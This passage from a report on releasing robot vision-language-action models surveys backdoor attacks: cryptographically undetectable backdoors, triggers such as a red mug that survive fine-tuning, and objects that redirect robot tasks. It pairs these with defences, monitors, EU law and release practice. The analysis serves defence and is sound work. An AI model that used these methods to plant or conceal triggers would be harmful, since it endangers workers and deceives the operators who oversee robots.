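The strongest theoretical result comes from Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They consider a classifier that sorts inputs into two classes, +1 and −1. Write h for an honestly trained classifier and h̃ for one with a backdoor. An attacker with a secret key can turn any input x into a very similar input x′ for which

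h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test T that runs in a feasible amount of time,

P(T accepts h̃) − P(T accepts h) ≈ 0

In the black-box version, T can only submit inputs and see the outputs, while in the white-box version T receives the complete model, including its weights.

The black-box result holds for every training procedure. The attacker adds a signature check to the model that does nothing until an input contains a signature made with the secret key. Without the key, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the original and altered models differ. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Release signatures depend on the same assumption, so if it were false, someone could also forge the signature on version 2.4. An inspector who read the weights might still notice the added check, because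 this construction does not hide it.

The white-box result covers far fewer models. Goldwasser and colleagues prove it for two kinds of network with a single hidden layer, in which the first layer consists of random numbers. The attacker follows the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with those random numbers. For one kind of network, detecting the tampering would mean solving lattice problems, which are also the basis of much quantum-resistant cryptography. For the other, it would mean finding a faint planted pattern in random data, a problem called sparse PCA that researchers believe is infeasible at the relevant sizes.

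A large VLA has many layers, and training changes their initially random weights. Goldwasser and colleagues call their white-box result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive that training. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the result to any training method, but only if the honest procedure also ends with obfuscation, a step that rewrites the network to hide how it works. Ordinary VLA releases do not include this step.

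The black-box result carries over more easily, since anyone who controls a model file could in principle add a check to it. Testing through inputs and outputs therefore can't rule out a backdoor in a model from an untrusted source, however long the testing lasts, though some planted triggers may still be detectable. The trigger also has to reach the model intact. An attacker can type an exact string into an instruction, but a camera adds noise to every image, so a physical trigger would need a construction that tolerates errors.

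*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) narrows the threat further by proving that a trigger planted only through the labels of poisoned training data can't have this cryptographic protection. Training has taught the model to recognise the trigger, so a defender with as many labelled examples can train a model to recognise it too. Experiments on four language models agreed with the proof. But the defender needs examples with and without the trigger, which the developer of version 2.4 is unlikely to have before something goes wrong. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who write the weights directly.

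### Triggers planted in robot models

Experiments on VLAs have used much simpler triggers, such as a mug on the table. *BadVLA* (2025) was the first attack of this kind designed for VLAs. *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) then presented INFUSE, an attack on base models meant to survive the customer's fine-tuning. The table gives average task success, measured for INFUSE after fine-tuning on clean data.

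| Experiment | Unaltered model, no trigger | Altered model, no trigger | Altered model, trigger in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA on OpenVLA, simulation, red mug | 97.5% | 96.7% | 1.3% |
| INFUSE on OpenVLA, simulation | 96.4% | 95.0% | 3.1% |
| INFUSE on π0.5, simulation | 96.8% | 90.7% | 8.2% |
| INFUSE on OpenVLA-OFT, real Franka arm | 29.3% | 28.3% | 5.3% |

In simulation, the altered models performed nearly as well as the originals until the trigger appeared, and then they almost always failed. The INFUSE hardware test is weaker evidence, because the robot also failed in most of its attempts with the unaltered model. INFUSE also lowered π0.5's success rate without the trigger by about 6 points. A developer might notice such a drop by comparing the altered model with a clean copy of the base model, which a customer who downloads the altered model doesn't have.

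Both papers summarise the effect in one number:

attack success = (1 − s_trigger / c_trigger) × s_normal / c_normal

Here s is the success rate of the altered model and c is that of the unaltered one, each with or without the trigger in view. The result is capped at 100%. On the Franka arm, the average was 79.8%, which can make the effect seem larger than the fall in task success from 28.3% to 5.3%.

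The evidence conflicts on whether fine-tuning removes a hidden trigger. *BadVLA* reports attack success between 71% and 100% after the altered model was fine-tuned on other groups of tasks. When Zhou and colleagues tested BadVLA after fine-tuning on clean data, its attack success averaged 32% on OpenVLA and 45% on π0.5. The two papers used different training sequences, and Zhou and colleagues had an interest in showing that BadVLA fades because they were comparing it with their own attack, INFUSE. INFUSE scored 95% and 86% in the same comparison because it altered parts of the network that fine-tuning barely changes. The developer of version 2.4 therefore can't assume that training on bags has removed a trigger from the base model.

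*AttackVLA* (2025) describes an attack in which an object and a phrase together make the robot carry out a different task of the attacker's choice, rather than simply fail. In simulation, the attack succeeded in 75% of triggered runs with OpenVLA and 48% with π0-FAST. On a Franka arm running π0-FAST, it succeeded in 50%, and the altered model completed 60% of its normal tasks. An older attack, meant to leave the arm motionless, worked more than 90% of the time on π0-FAST in simulation but only 20% of the time on the arm.

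In all of these laboratory demonstrations, researchers planted triggers in their own copies of the models. The demonstrations show that the attack is possible, but not that anyone has used it against a robot at work. Gong and colleagues trace how a backdoored checkpoint could lead to unsafe movement, but they also describe a risk rather than an incident. A lack of reported cases would be only mildly reassuring, because a warehouse would probably record a triggered failure as an ordinary dropped jar.

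### Provenance and independent retraining

A signed record of the data and training steps takes little work to produce if the training system issues it automatically. Once someone had found a hidden trigger, the record would help the developer trace the affected releases. It wouldn't reveal the trigger, because a publisher can unknowingly sign poisoned data.

Cryptographic methods can also prove that a trainer ran a stated algorithm on stated data. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, because their white-box attack changes only those. The customer could supply the numbers, or several servers could generate them jointly, which is safe as long as one server is honest. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training. The proof also helps only a customer who can specify the data and algorithm, and the warehouse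 pays the developer because it can't.

In independent retraining, a second party trains the model again from the same data, with its own computers and random numbers. The new model won't have a trigger that the first party introduced through the weights or the random numbers, but retraining reproduces a trigger that is in the data. The retrained model has to replace the original, because comparing their weights wouldn't show whether the original had a trigger. The weights would differ even if both parties trained honestly.

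The main obstacle to independent retraining is the computing it requires, which Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Betrays*, call prohibitive for a full VLA. A customer also often can't get the original data. Repeating only the fine-tuning takes much less computing but leaves the base model unchanged. The case for independent retraining is sound in principle, but it would be stronger if someone tried it on a VLA with a known trigger.

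### Inspecting weights and internal activity

An inspector can examine weights without knowing the trigger or moving a robot. In *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), the language model Claude Opus 5.5 examined 114 altered checkpoints and 103 unaltered ones, none of them VLAs. It cleared 96 of the unaltered checkpoints but also 47 of the altered ones. A purpose-built detector did better on a held-out set, catching 32 of 35 altered checkpoints and wrongly flagging 3 of 31 unaltered ones. The researchers chose some of its features to match the traces their own attack leaves, so it may do worse against other attacks.

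False alarms would be a problem in routine use. If one public checkpoint in 1,000 contained a trigger, a detector with this error rate would flag nearly 100 clean checkpoints for each bad one.

*TrojanMaxxing* (2026) reports a test on vision-language models, which developers often use to build VLAs. A language-model agent that could read only the weights flagged every altered model and no clean ones. But the alterations were direct edits in a few places, which left unusually large values beside smooth neighbouring layers. Triggers that an attacker introduces through training may leave less obvious traces.

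Another option is to monitor the model's internal activity while the robot works. *TMT* (2026) describes a monitor that learns what this activity looks like in trusted runs without a trigger and raises an alarm when later activity differs. The researchers fitted the monitor on three simulated tasks and tested it on others.

| Attack | Triggered runs detected | Normal runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
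| BadVLA | 100% | 0.57% |
| GoBA, which redirects the robot to another goal | 83.4% | 8.57% |
| DropVLA, which opens the gripper | 73.6% | 0% |

The monitor also caught every triggered run on a real arm with π0.5, without false alarms. These are the best results so far for VLAs, though the comparison with other detectors was made after the fact. At 10,000 picks a week, a false-alarm rate of 8.57% would stop the warehouse robot about 860 times each week. Part of the monitor uses an earlier suspicious run to choose which layers to watch, so it works best after the robot has encountered the trigger.

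Two related defences try to keep the robot working. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) looks for a small image region with an abnormal influence on the model and masks it. Li and colleagues mask the suspicious region and reconstruct the image without the trigger. Both report much lower attack success rates with little loss on normal tasks. They target visual triggers, so a trigger word in the instruction needs a different defence. The developer would also have to check that the software never masks a jar in a crowded bin.

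Degrading the camera image does little to stop these attacks. Heavy compression reduced INFUSE's success rate only from 95.3% to 87.5%. *AttackVLA* reports that adding a protective sentence before each instruction cut attack success to zero, but also cut success on normal tasks to zero.

### Training the trigger out

INFUSE was designed to survive fine-tuning on trusted data, which would otherwise be an attractive defense because the developer does it anyway. Such fine-tuning also worked poorly on vision-language models in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026). On one model, it left attack success above 83% for five of six attacks. On another, it nearly eliminated one attack, but the model's score on normal questions fell from 83.56 to 8.66. The paper's own method uses 64 clean examples to find the directions in the weights that the attack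 appears to have taken over, then removes only those. It reduced attack success to zero in every setting and mostly preserved normal performance. It is not yet known whether this works on a VLA that controls an arm.

*TMT* includes a method for removing hidden triggers from VLAs. One copy of the altered model runs on scenes without the trigger, and a second copy is trained to act the same way when the trigger is in view. Success on triggered tasks rose to between 92.2% and 95.5%, while normal success changed by at most 2.2%. The method needs matched scenes with and without the trigger, so the developer has to find the trigger first. It is a good repair after an incident, but the repaired model is a new release candidate.

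*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that some backdoors can be removed or weakened without first being detected. The guarantee depends on mathematical properties of the correct answers. It would apply to the bin-picking robot only if someone showed that correct arm movements have those properties, which would be hard for a task that involves contact and crumpled bags.

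### Limits that don't depend on the model

Physical limits apply whether or not anyone has found the trigger. A separate controller can cap the arm's speed and force and keep it inside its workspace, and a closed cell can keep people out of reach. Halving the speed of a moving mass cuts its energy in a collision to a quarter. The limits have to be outside the model's control, and a model update shouldn't be able to loosen them.

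The limits slow picking and reduce the working area. They also don't block ordinary movements that are used to cause harm. Opening the gripper is part of every pick, so if a blue mug makes version 2.4 open it too early, the jar will still fall and break, although the closed cell keeps people from standing underneath.

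## Developers' published practice and the records the law requires

A warehouse that buys a robot or downloads a model can't watch the developer test it, but it can see model cards (short documents on a model's purpose, tests and limits), release posts and lists of files. The table compares what five companies had made public by late 2026. "No public evidence" means that a company's public release documents don't show the practice, though the company may still follow it internally.

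| | Google DeepMind (Gemini Robotics) | NVIDIA (Isaac GR00T) | Physical Intelligence (π0, π0.5) | Figure and 1X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed weights where users download them | No public evidence for On-Device 2; ER 2 runs on Google's servers | Signed in NVIDIA's own catalogue; no signature file for N1.6 on Hugging Face | No public evidence | No public evidence |
| Naming and withdrawal of versions | Numbers; announced shutdown dates for ER models | Numbers and an "early access" label; no public evidence on withdrawal | Numbers; no public evidence on withdrawal | Names such as Helix (Figure) and Redwood (1X); no public evidence on withdrawal |
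| Comparison with the previous version | Success rates for On-Device 2, benchmarks for ER 2 | Description of changes in N1.7, without success rates | Results in research papers | Company posts on selected results |
| Red-teaming | Internal, with no results on the model card | No public evidence | No public evidence | No public evidence |
| Who can block a release | A safety council exists; no public evidence of a veto | No public evidence | No public evidence | No public evidence |
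| Outside check before release | No public evidence | No public evidence | No public evidence | No public evidence |

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind released three robot models in July 2026. Gemini Robotics 2 is a VLA that can control a humanoid's whole body. On-Device 2 is a smaller VLA that runs on the robot's own computer, and ER 2 (for "embodied reasoning") plans tasks and passes instructions to a VLA. Any developer can use ER 2 through Google's AI Studio, but only early-access partners can use the two VLAs (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*).

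Gemini Robotics 2 is the most physically capable of the three models but has the least documentation. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* listed cards for ER 2 and On-Device 2 but none for Gemini Robotics 2. The smaller VLA's card, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), can't substitute for the missing one because it excludes the risks of mobile robots and of whole-body control, the main ability that Gemini Robotics 2 adds. According to the card, these risks are out of scope because Google DeepMind tested mainly two-armed robots standing in place.

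The On-Device 2 card compares two versions directly. The company taught both versions tasks on robots absent from their main training and measured success as the amount of training data per task grew.

| Robot | On-Device 1, least to most data | On-Device 2, least to most data |
|---|---|---|
| SO101 | 0% → 6.7% | 6.7% → 53.3% |
| Dexmate | 13.3% → 33.3% | 24.4% → 75.6% |

The card doesn't give the number of trials. The SO101 percentages are consistent with as few as 15 trials per point, in which case the final scores would be 8 successes for the new version and 1 for the old. If the two versions were equally good, the new one would lead by that much less than 1% of the time, so the improvement is probably real even if the test was that small. But the test measures how well each version learns a new robot, so a customer who already uses On-Device 1 to pick jars couldn't tell from it whether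 On-Device 2 drops more of them.

Google DeepMind also reports red-teaming On-Device 2 on specific robots and tracking collision rates, motion quality and performance in unfamiliar conditions, but it gives none of the rates. Its 2025 *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* named jailbreaks of robot models as a misuse risk and linked to the forecasting method of Majumdar and colleagues as an example of automated red-teaming. The On-Device 2 card improves on this by describing tests the company has carried out, but it no longer mentions jailbreaks.

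*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that ER 2 is better than its predecessor, ER 1.6, at choosing and ordering a robot's actions. Hansen and Xu tested both planners with a VLA on a real robot, with a VLA in simulation, and with a person steering the robot remotely. The last set-up is a useful control because a planner's mistakes are easier to see when a competent person carries out its instructions. ER 2 also had to identify which of five stages of a task each video frame showed. It was right 57.4% of the time, the best result among the models compared, but a planner that misjudges progress could tell the arm to start the next step before it has finished the current one.

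The ER 2 card is less useful than these benchmarks. For the model's limitations, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) refers readers to the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash, the general-purpose model on which ER 2 is built. The ER 2 card also bars safety-critical uses, including settings where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury or property damage. A strict reading could exclude even the bin-picking robot, since a broken jar is property damage.

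The terms are hard to reconcile with the company's advertising. Parada describes ER 2 detecting people and bringing a robot to a safe stop when someone comes too close, and calls this a key requirement of the safety standards for robots that work beside people. The terms and this description are compatible only if the stop is an additional safeguard and some other system protects the person. The On-Device 2 card recommends roughly that arrangement, with low-level controllers and safety mechanisms specific to the hardware.

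Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* says the company consults a Responsibility and Safety Council but doesn't say whether the council can stop a release. The company refers readers to a separate technical report for its safety tests.

### Sixteen days to change planners

ER 2 and its predecessors run on Google's servers, so Google decides how long each version stays available. According to the change log for its Gemini programming interface (Google, 2026), Google released ER 1.6 on 14 April and shut down ER 1.5 on 30 April, 16 days later. When Google released ER 2 on 30 July, it announced that it would shut down ER 1.6 on 31 August. That schedule would make ER 1.6 available for about four and a half months.

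All of these were preview versions. The notice periods are long enough to run a 30-hour regression test but leave little time to repair any regression it finds. Once the old planner is gone, the warehouse can't roll back to it or use it as the fixed reference in later tests.

A remote model can also change while its name stays the same. In October 2026, Google began routing requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The change log describes no rerouting for the robotics models, but a robot that uses a general Gemini model as its planner could receive instructions from a different model while every file on the robot stays the same. The developer never receives the model's weights, so the manifest can't include their digest. The developer can at least record the model name it requested and the one the service reports, and send a fixed set of test requests every day to check for changes.

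### NVIDIA

NVIDIA signs all the models it publishes in its own NGC catalogue, but its release post for GR00T N1.7 directs users to Hugging Face and GitHub. In April 2026, the Hugging Face file list for NVIDIA's *GR00T-N1.6-3B* contained the weights, several configuration files and a statistics file, but no signature file. The page showed a "verified" label, but this applies to the saved change on the site and doesn't give a robot a publisher's signature to check offline.

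NVIDIA's staff had also merged the page's history into a single commit, so users could no longer see how the files had changed. A warehouse that downloads such a model should keep its own copy and compute and sign its own manifest. This protects against changes made after the download, but not before it.

NVIDIA (2026) describes N1.7 as a "drop-in swap" for users of N1.6, who point their software to the new model and keep their robot's configuration. The claim concerns the interface, the first of Qin and colleagues' four checks. N1.7 has a new vision-language network, and its training includes 20,854 hours of video filmed from a human's point of view, compared with a few thousand hours of remote-controlled robot data for N1.6. Changes of that size call for a complete regression test, even if installation is easy.

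The same post calls N1.7 "factory-floor ready" because its licence permits commercial use. But a copy of NVIDIA's instructions on Hugging Face warns early-access users that guarantees of support and stability are limited until the general release. A commercial licence allows a factory to use the model but does not show that the model is reliable enough for the work.

NVIDIA's model card for the N1.7 base model, in a copy that another user uploaded, lists 57 simulated tasks and laboratory tests such as packing groceries, but gives no success rates for any of them. It does give the time per prediction on nine kinds of computer, which ranges from 27.9 to 342.8 milliseconds depending on the machine and software.

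The copy also appears to contain an error about training data. For one variant of the model, it names the Fractal dataset but links to and describes the Bridge dataset. If NVIDIA's original has the same error, a developer who took the scaling statistics from the linked data would have the wrong file for that variant.

NVIDIA's *GR00T-N1.7-ApplePnP-V1* (2026) shows how little a model card for a finished skill may include. NVIDIA trained the model on 402 demonstrations to pick up apples with a Unitree G1 humanoid. The company evaluated it on a physical robot, but the card doesn't give the number of attempts or successes. NVIDIA tells developers to test the separate components and the whole system further with data from their own use case.

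In its earlier card for N1.6, on Hugging Face, NVIDIA says it had not tested the model for critical uses that require functional safety, meaning protective functions that have to work with a known reliability. It also answers "Yes" when asked whether the model met prescribed quality standards, but does not name the standards.

NVIDIA also runs Halos, a safety programme that it started for cars and later extended to robots. Halos includes a laboratory that inspects how partners combine NVIDIA's hardware and software with their own products. An American body has accredited the laboratory, which gives it some outside oversight, but NVIDIA owns it. No public evidence shows that the laboratory has compared one GR00T release with another.

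Vague safety documentation is common outside robotics too. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. Nearly all had a card and 75.2% had safety-specific fields, but the safety sections often gave only general disclaimers, with no test procedure or observed failure. More popular models were no better documented. A robot developer could improve on this in a few lines by giving the number of episodes, the results for both versions and the digest of the package tested.

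### Physical Intelligence, Figure and 1X

Physical Intelligence leaves the final test to the user. Jayaraj describes the workflow for the company's public code as one in which a team runs the model, fine-tunes it on data from the team's own robot and then validates the result on that robot. This division of work is sensible because the company can't test on every customer's robot arm, but it means the user has to supply the regression test.

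Publishing the weights of π0 and π0.5 has produced more outside checking than any company's release process. LIBERO-PRO, RedVLA and Q-DEG found serious weaknesses in π0 or π0.5 without needing the developer's permission. These checks came after release, and no company had to act on them. Still, they give warehouse operators evidence that they don't have for Figure's Helix or 1X's Redwood, whose developers control access to the models. The public material from those two companies is mostly posts about selected achievements.

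Unitree, in China, also makes humanoids. The best-known outside check of its robots came from researchers who, without an invitation from the company, examined the robot's software and disclosed a Bluetooth flaw in 2025. They did not compare versions of a model. There is no public evidence of a signed model release, a veto over releases or an independent regression test at Unitree.

### The lawsuit against Figure

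A lawsuit against Figure has raised the question of who can stop a robot's release. Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, filed it in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. According to Newsio's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower* (2025), he alleges that Figure dismissed him in September, days after he made his most direct and best-documented safety complaints. He says he had warned top executives that the robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull".

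Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Gruendel also alleges Figure rejected several of his safety concerns and proposals for reducing risk because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly. He sued two months after investors valued the company at $39 billion (Ngo, *Engineer says he was fired*, 2025). According to a news summary by AllMind, Figure denies the claims, says it fired him for poor performance and intends to contest the case.

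These reports were published within about a week of the filing and contain allegations and a denial, but no court finding. There is no public evidence of a later judgment or settlement, so the case can't support a conclusion about how safe Figure's robots are. Whatever its outcome, a published rule on who may hold back a release, and who may overrule that person, would give customers something to rely on when a safety officer and a chief executive disagree.

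### What EU law makes manufacturers keep

From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces a 2006 directive. It applies to a robot as a finished machine, so the duties fall mainly on the company that puts the complete bin-picking robot on the market. The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act require further records, starting on later dates.

| Record | Law | How long |
|---|---|---|
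| Interventions, and versions of safety software uploaded after the sale | Machinery Regulation | Five years after the upload |
| Data on safety-related decisions by software-based safety systems, in machines with self-evolving behaviour or varying autonomy | Machinery Regulation | One year after collection |
| Technical documentation | Machinery Regulation | At least ten years |
| Automatic logs of events | AI Act, for high-risk systems | At least six months |
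| Technical documentation, with test reports | AI Act, for high-risk systems | Ten years |
| Technical documentation, with a list of software components | Cyber Resilience Act | At least ten years, or the support period if longer |

The first two records exist so that a national authority can check whether the machine complies, and the authority must give reasons when it requests them. The Machinery Regulation doesn't give the warehouse a right to see them. A customer who wants access to the developer's logs after an accident should include that right in the purchase contract.

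The Machinery Regulation requires the manufacturer to identify the software and data that are critical for safety and protect them against accidental or deliberate corruption. The machine must also be able to show, at any time, which installed software it needs to operate safely. The regulation doesn't prescribe digital signatures, but for the bin-picking robot, a signed manifest and a display of its root digest would be a good way to meet both duties.

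The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software and any modification of the software or its configuration. This wording covers more than safety software, so installing version 2.4 or replacing its scaling file should leave a trace even if the model has no safety role. A useful entry would contain the time, the root digests before and after the change, the signature check result and the name of whoever approved the change. The law doesn't require the entry to include a regression test result, but the developer can add a link to one with very little effort.

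### When a VLA counts as safety software

The five-year log covers "safety software", so the manufacturer has to decide whether the VLA is part of it. The Machinery Regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase the risk. Whether a given model performs such a function depends on how the rest of the robot works.

Suppose the arm works in a closed cell, where a switch on the door cuts the power and a separate controller limits speed and force. These measures protect people even if version 2.4 moves the arm incorrectly, so the model does not perform a safety function. If the warehouse removes the cell and relies on version 2.4 to slow the arm when its cameras show a person, that slowing is a protective measure. The model's versions then belong in the five-year log, and the one-year rule for decision data probably applies as well.

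The stray box cutter is a harder case. If the manufacturer's risk assessment accepts the danger of blades because "the model has learned not to pick them up", the model has a safety function even though nobody calls it a safety component. A practical test is to delete every sentence in the risk assessment that assumes the model will behave safely. If the remaining measures keep the risk acceptable, the model is ordinary control software; otherwise, the manufacturer is relying on it for safety.

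Notified bodies, independent organisations designated by EU member states, hold the clearest outside veto over the release of robot models. They must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, as well as such systems built into a machine. A manufacturer can't sell these products in the EU without the notified body's approval.

It is uncertain whether a VLA with fixed weights has "self-evolving behaviour". On a narrow reading, the phrase covers only systems that keep learning after sale, which would exclude version 2.4 because it stops learning before release. On a broad reading, it covers any behaviour that came from machine learning. The narrow reading fits the word "evolving" better, but the broad one fits the rule's purpose better, since nobody can inspect the learned behaviour whether or not the system keeps learning after sale.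 A manufacturer that relies on a VLA to protect people should plan for the stricter treatment until authorities or courts decide which reading applies.

Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work once the area was clear. In a separate test, its error in locating key events in a video averaged 0.96 seconds. Those events were moments such as when to stop pouring coffee, so the figure isn't a stopping time for people. But at 1.6 metres a second, the walking speed safety engineers commonly assume, a person covers about 1.5 metres in 0.96 seconds. A manufacturer that used ER 2 as the only protection would therefore need a measured stopping time, and would also be ignoring Google DeepMind's ban on safety-critical use.

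The Machinery Regulation also makes adversarial testing relevant, because it requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazardous situation, where the circumstances and risks call for it. Published attacks make it harder for a manufacturer to call a similar attack unforeseeable. For machines whose safety-related operations depend on sensor data, the technical documentation must also, where appropriate, describe the system's limits and its testing and validation.

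### The AI Act after the Omnibus

According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU's Digital Omnibus, which amends the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety laws.

Under the political agreement that the Council and the European Parliament announced in May 2026, the AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission is to add requirements for AI in machinery to the Machinery Regulation. For most robot manufacturers, the AI Act's articles are therefore best read as a guide to what the Commission may add. The articles can still apply directly if a robot's use is on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

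The AI Act comes closer than the other laws to requiring a release gate. Developers of high-risk systems must test them before sale against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they set in advance. The documentation must include test logs and reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. A handwritten signature might satisfy this, but a cryptographic signature tied to the package's root digest would be much better evidence. The Act does not require a comparison with the previous version, so a candidate that succeeds 91% of the time could pass a fixed 90% threshold even if the previous version succeeded 97% of the time.

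High-risk systems must also record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that others can identify risks and significant changes. Developers and users must keep the logs they control for at least six months. That is short for robot incidents, because if a robot mishandles jars only when the warehouse stocks certain goods each December, the previous year's logs may be gone by the time the fault recurs.

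### When an update needs a new assessment

Both laws use the term "substantial modification", but with different tests.

| | Machinery Regulation | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Was the change planned? | Only changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan can count | Only changes outside the original conformity assessment can count |
| What must the change do? | Create a new hazard or increase a risk, and require new guards or protective devices that alter the safety controls, or new measures for stability or strength | Affect compliance with the high-risk requirements, or change the intended purpose |
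| Who becomes responsible? | Whoever makes the modification takes on the manufacturer's duties | Another company that makes the modification takes on the provider's duties |

Suppose version 2.4 throws bags a short distance into the box, which version 2.3 never did. If the closed cell still contains everything that might fly out, the machine probably needs no new guard, and the update is not a substantial modification under the Machinery Regulation. If the new movement requires a higher fence and a change to the safety controls, and the manufacturer had not planned for it, the update probably is a substantial modification. To decide which case applies, the developer has to compare speeds, forces and where objects end up, as well as completed picks.

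The word "planned" gives manufacturers a reason to describe their release process early. At the first assessment, the developer could specify that later versions may handle new goods but may not exceed certain speeds, and that each must pass a stated release gate. An update within those limits would be a planned change. A promise of "future AI improvements" would be too vague, since an assessor couldn't tell which updates it covered.

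A customer can also take on the manufacturer's duties. This happens if the warehouse fine-tunes version 2.3 itself, the manufacturer had not planned for the change, and the change meets the other conditions. The warehouse would then need the risk assessment and technical documentation for the part it changed. Before letting staff retrain the robot, the warehouse should ask the manufacturer which changes its risk assessment already covers.

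### Security updates

The Cyber Resilience Act (2024/2847) covers most products with software and a data connection, including connected robots. Its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must then handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period of at least five years, unless people will use the product for less time. They must also distribute updates securely and normally keep each security update available for at least ten years.

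A five-year support period is hard to meet with planners that are withdrawn after a few months. If the bin-picking robot depended on a remote model that stayed available only as long as ER 1.6, its manufacturer would need roughly a dozen replacements in five years, and each would have to go through the release gate. If the manufacturer can keep the planner on its own computers, it avoids these forced replacements but has to maintain the planner itself.

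Manufacturers have to provide security updates separately from updates that change functions, where technically feasible. This works for a flaw like Unitree's Bluetooth one, since a programmer can repair the connection service without changing the model. It works poorly for a hidden trigger in the weights, because repairing them produces a new release candidate. The warehouse would then have to choose between waiting for tests and installing a quick update with unknown effects. In the meantime, it could slow the arm or stop using the robot.

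The Act favors automatic updates, but its recitals exempt products for industrial settings where an automatic update could interfere with operations. The warehouse can therefore download version 2.4 as soon as it appears and install it after the release-gate tests.

Reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, including for products already on the market. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. These deadlines are difficult to meet without a record of which release package is on which robot. An ordinary regression, such as a robot dropping more jars after fine-tuning, doesn't trigger the reporting duties because it is not an exploited vulnerability.

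### What the robot standards add

Standards turn general legal duties into engineering requirements. They are voluntary, but if the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a machine that conforms to it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

ISO 10218:2025, the main standard for industrial robots, has one part for the robot itself and another for the complete installation, including the gripper, the goods and the surrounding cell. The new edition makes the requirements for safety functions more explicit, incorporates earlier guidance on robots that share space with people, and adds cybersecurity requirements where an attack could affect safety. The two-part division suits robot foundation models well because an arm that is safe by itself can become dangerous when it picks up a tool such as a box cutter.

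The standard relies on safety functions with a stated reliability, such as a monitored speed limit, and doesn't contain a regression test for a learned policy. Many of these safety functions have to reach performance level d, a grade from a related standard that allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. Engineers establish this through circuit design, component failure data and checks that detect faults.

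Testing alone could not establish the same reliability for a VLA. The calculation is the same as for broken jars, with hours in place of episodes. Assuming a constant failure rate, the developer would need about three million hours without a dangerous failure to bring the upper bound on that rate down to one per million hours. That would take one robot around 340 years of continuous operation, or a hundred robots more than three years. Any retraining would restart the count. This is a strong practical reason to keep the speed limit and the emergency stop in a separate controller.

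That solution works less well for humanoids. A fixed arm with brakes can stop and hold its position, but a humanoid that loses power falls over, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. ISO is drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively. It covers hazards from losing stability, which the rules for fixed arms were not written to address.

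A safe stop for such a robot depends partly on the software that keeps it upright. If a new model version changes how the robot leans or carries a load, the developer has to retest the stop with that version, including mid-step and while the robot is holding a full box.

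## Release decisions and failures in driverless-car fleets

Outsiders can sometimes trace a fault in a driverless taxi from the update that caused it to the repair, which is rarely possible with other robots. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs thousands of these taxis in the United States. Their software uses neural networks to recognise what is on the road and predict what other road users will do. Waymo regularly updates the whole fleet, and US law requires it to report safety defects.

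The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, doesn't approve software in advance. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) explains that manufacturers certify their own vehicles. But if a manufacturer decides that a defect affects safety, it has to file a recall, even if it has already fixed the fault. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* reports that Waymo had repaired all 1,212 affected cars months before it recalled them for hitting obstacles such as chains and gates. Such a recall doesn't require a workshop visit. The published filing is useful for studying release testing because it gives the affected versions, the dates and often a short history of the fault.

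### Where robots differ from taxis

A driverless taxi should touch nothing, so any contact is a warning sign. The bin-picking robot touches something on every pick, and a camera may not show whether it has cracked the jar. Driverless cars can also be compared with human drivers on one measure, crashes per million miles, but a robot that picks jars, folds towels and opens doors needs a different measure for each task.

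Waymo owns its cars and knows which software is on each one. A robot developer's smaller fleet may be spread across customers who have fine-tuned the model and moved the robots' cameras. If an update makes a robot drop more jars, the manufacturer normally has no duty to report it publicly, and the intervention logs required by the EU's Machinery Regulation go only to authorities that request them. Waymo's record is therefore better evidence of how release decisions go wrong than of how often robot updates will fail.

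### How Waymo approves a release

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out twelve criteria for approving a release. All nine authors worked at Waymo, so this is the company's own account, and it includes neither the target values nor the results for any release. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the company applies the criteria before it releases safety-relevant software updates, moves into new areas or changes vehicle platform.

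| Concern | Criteria | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
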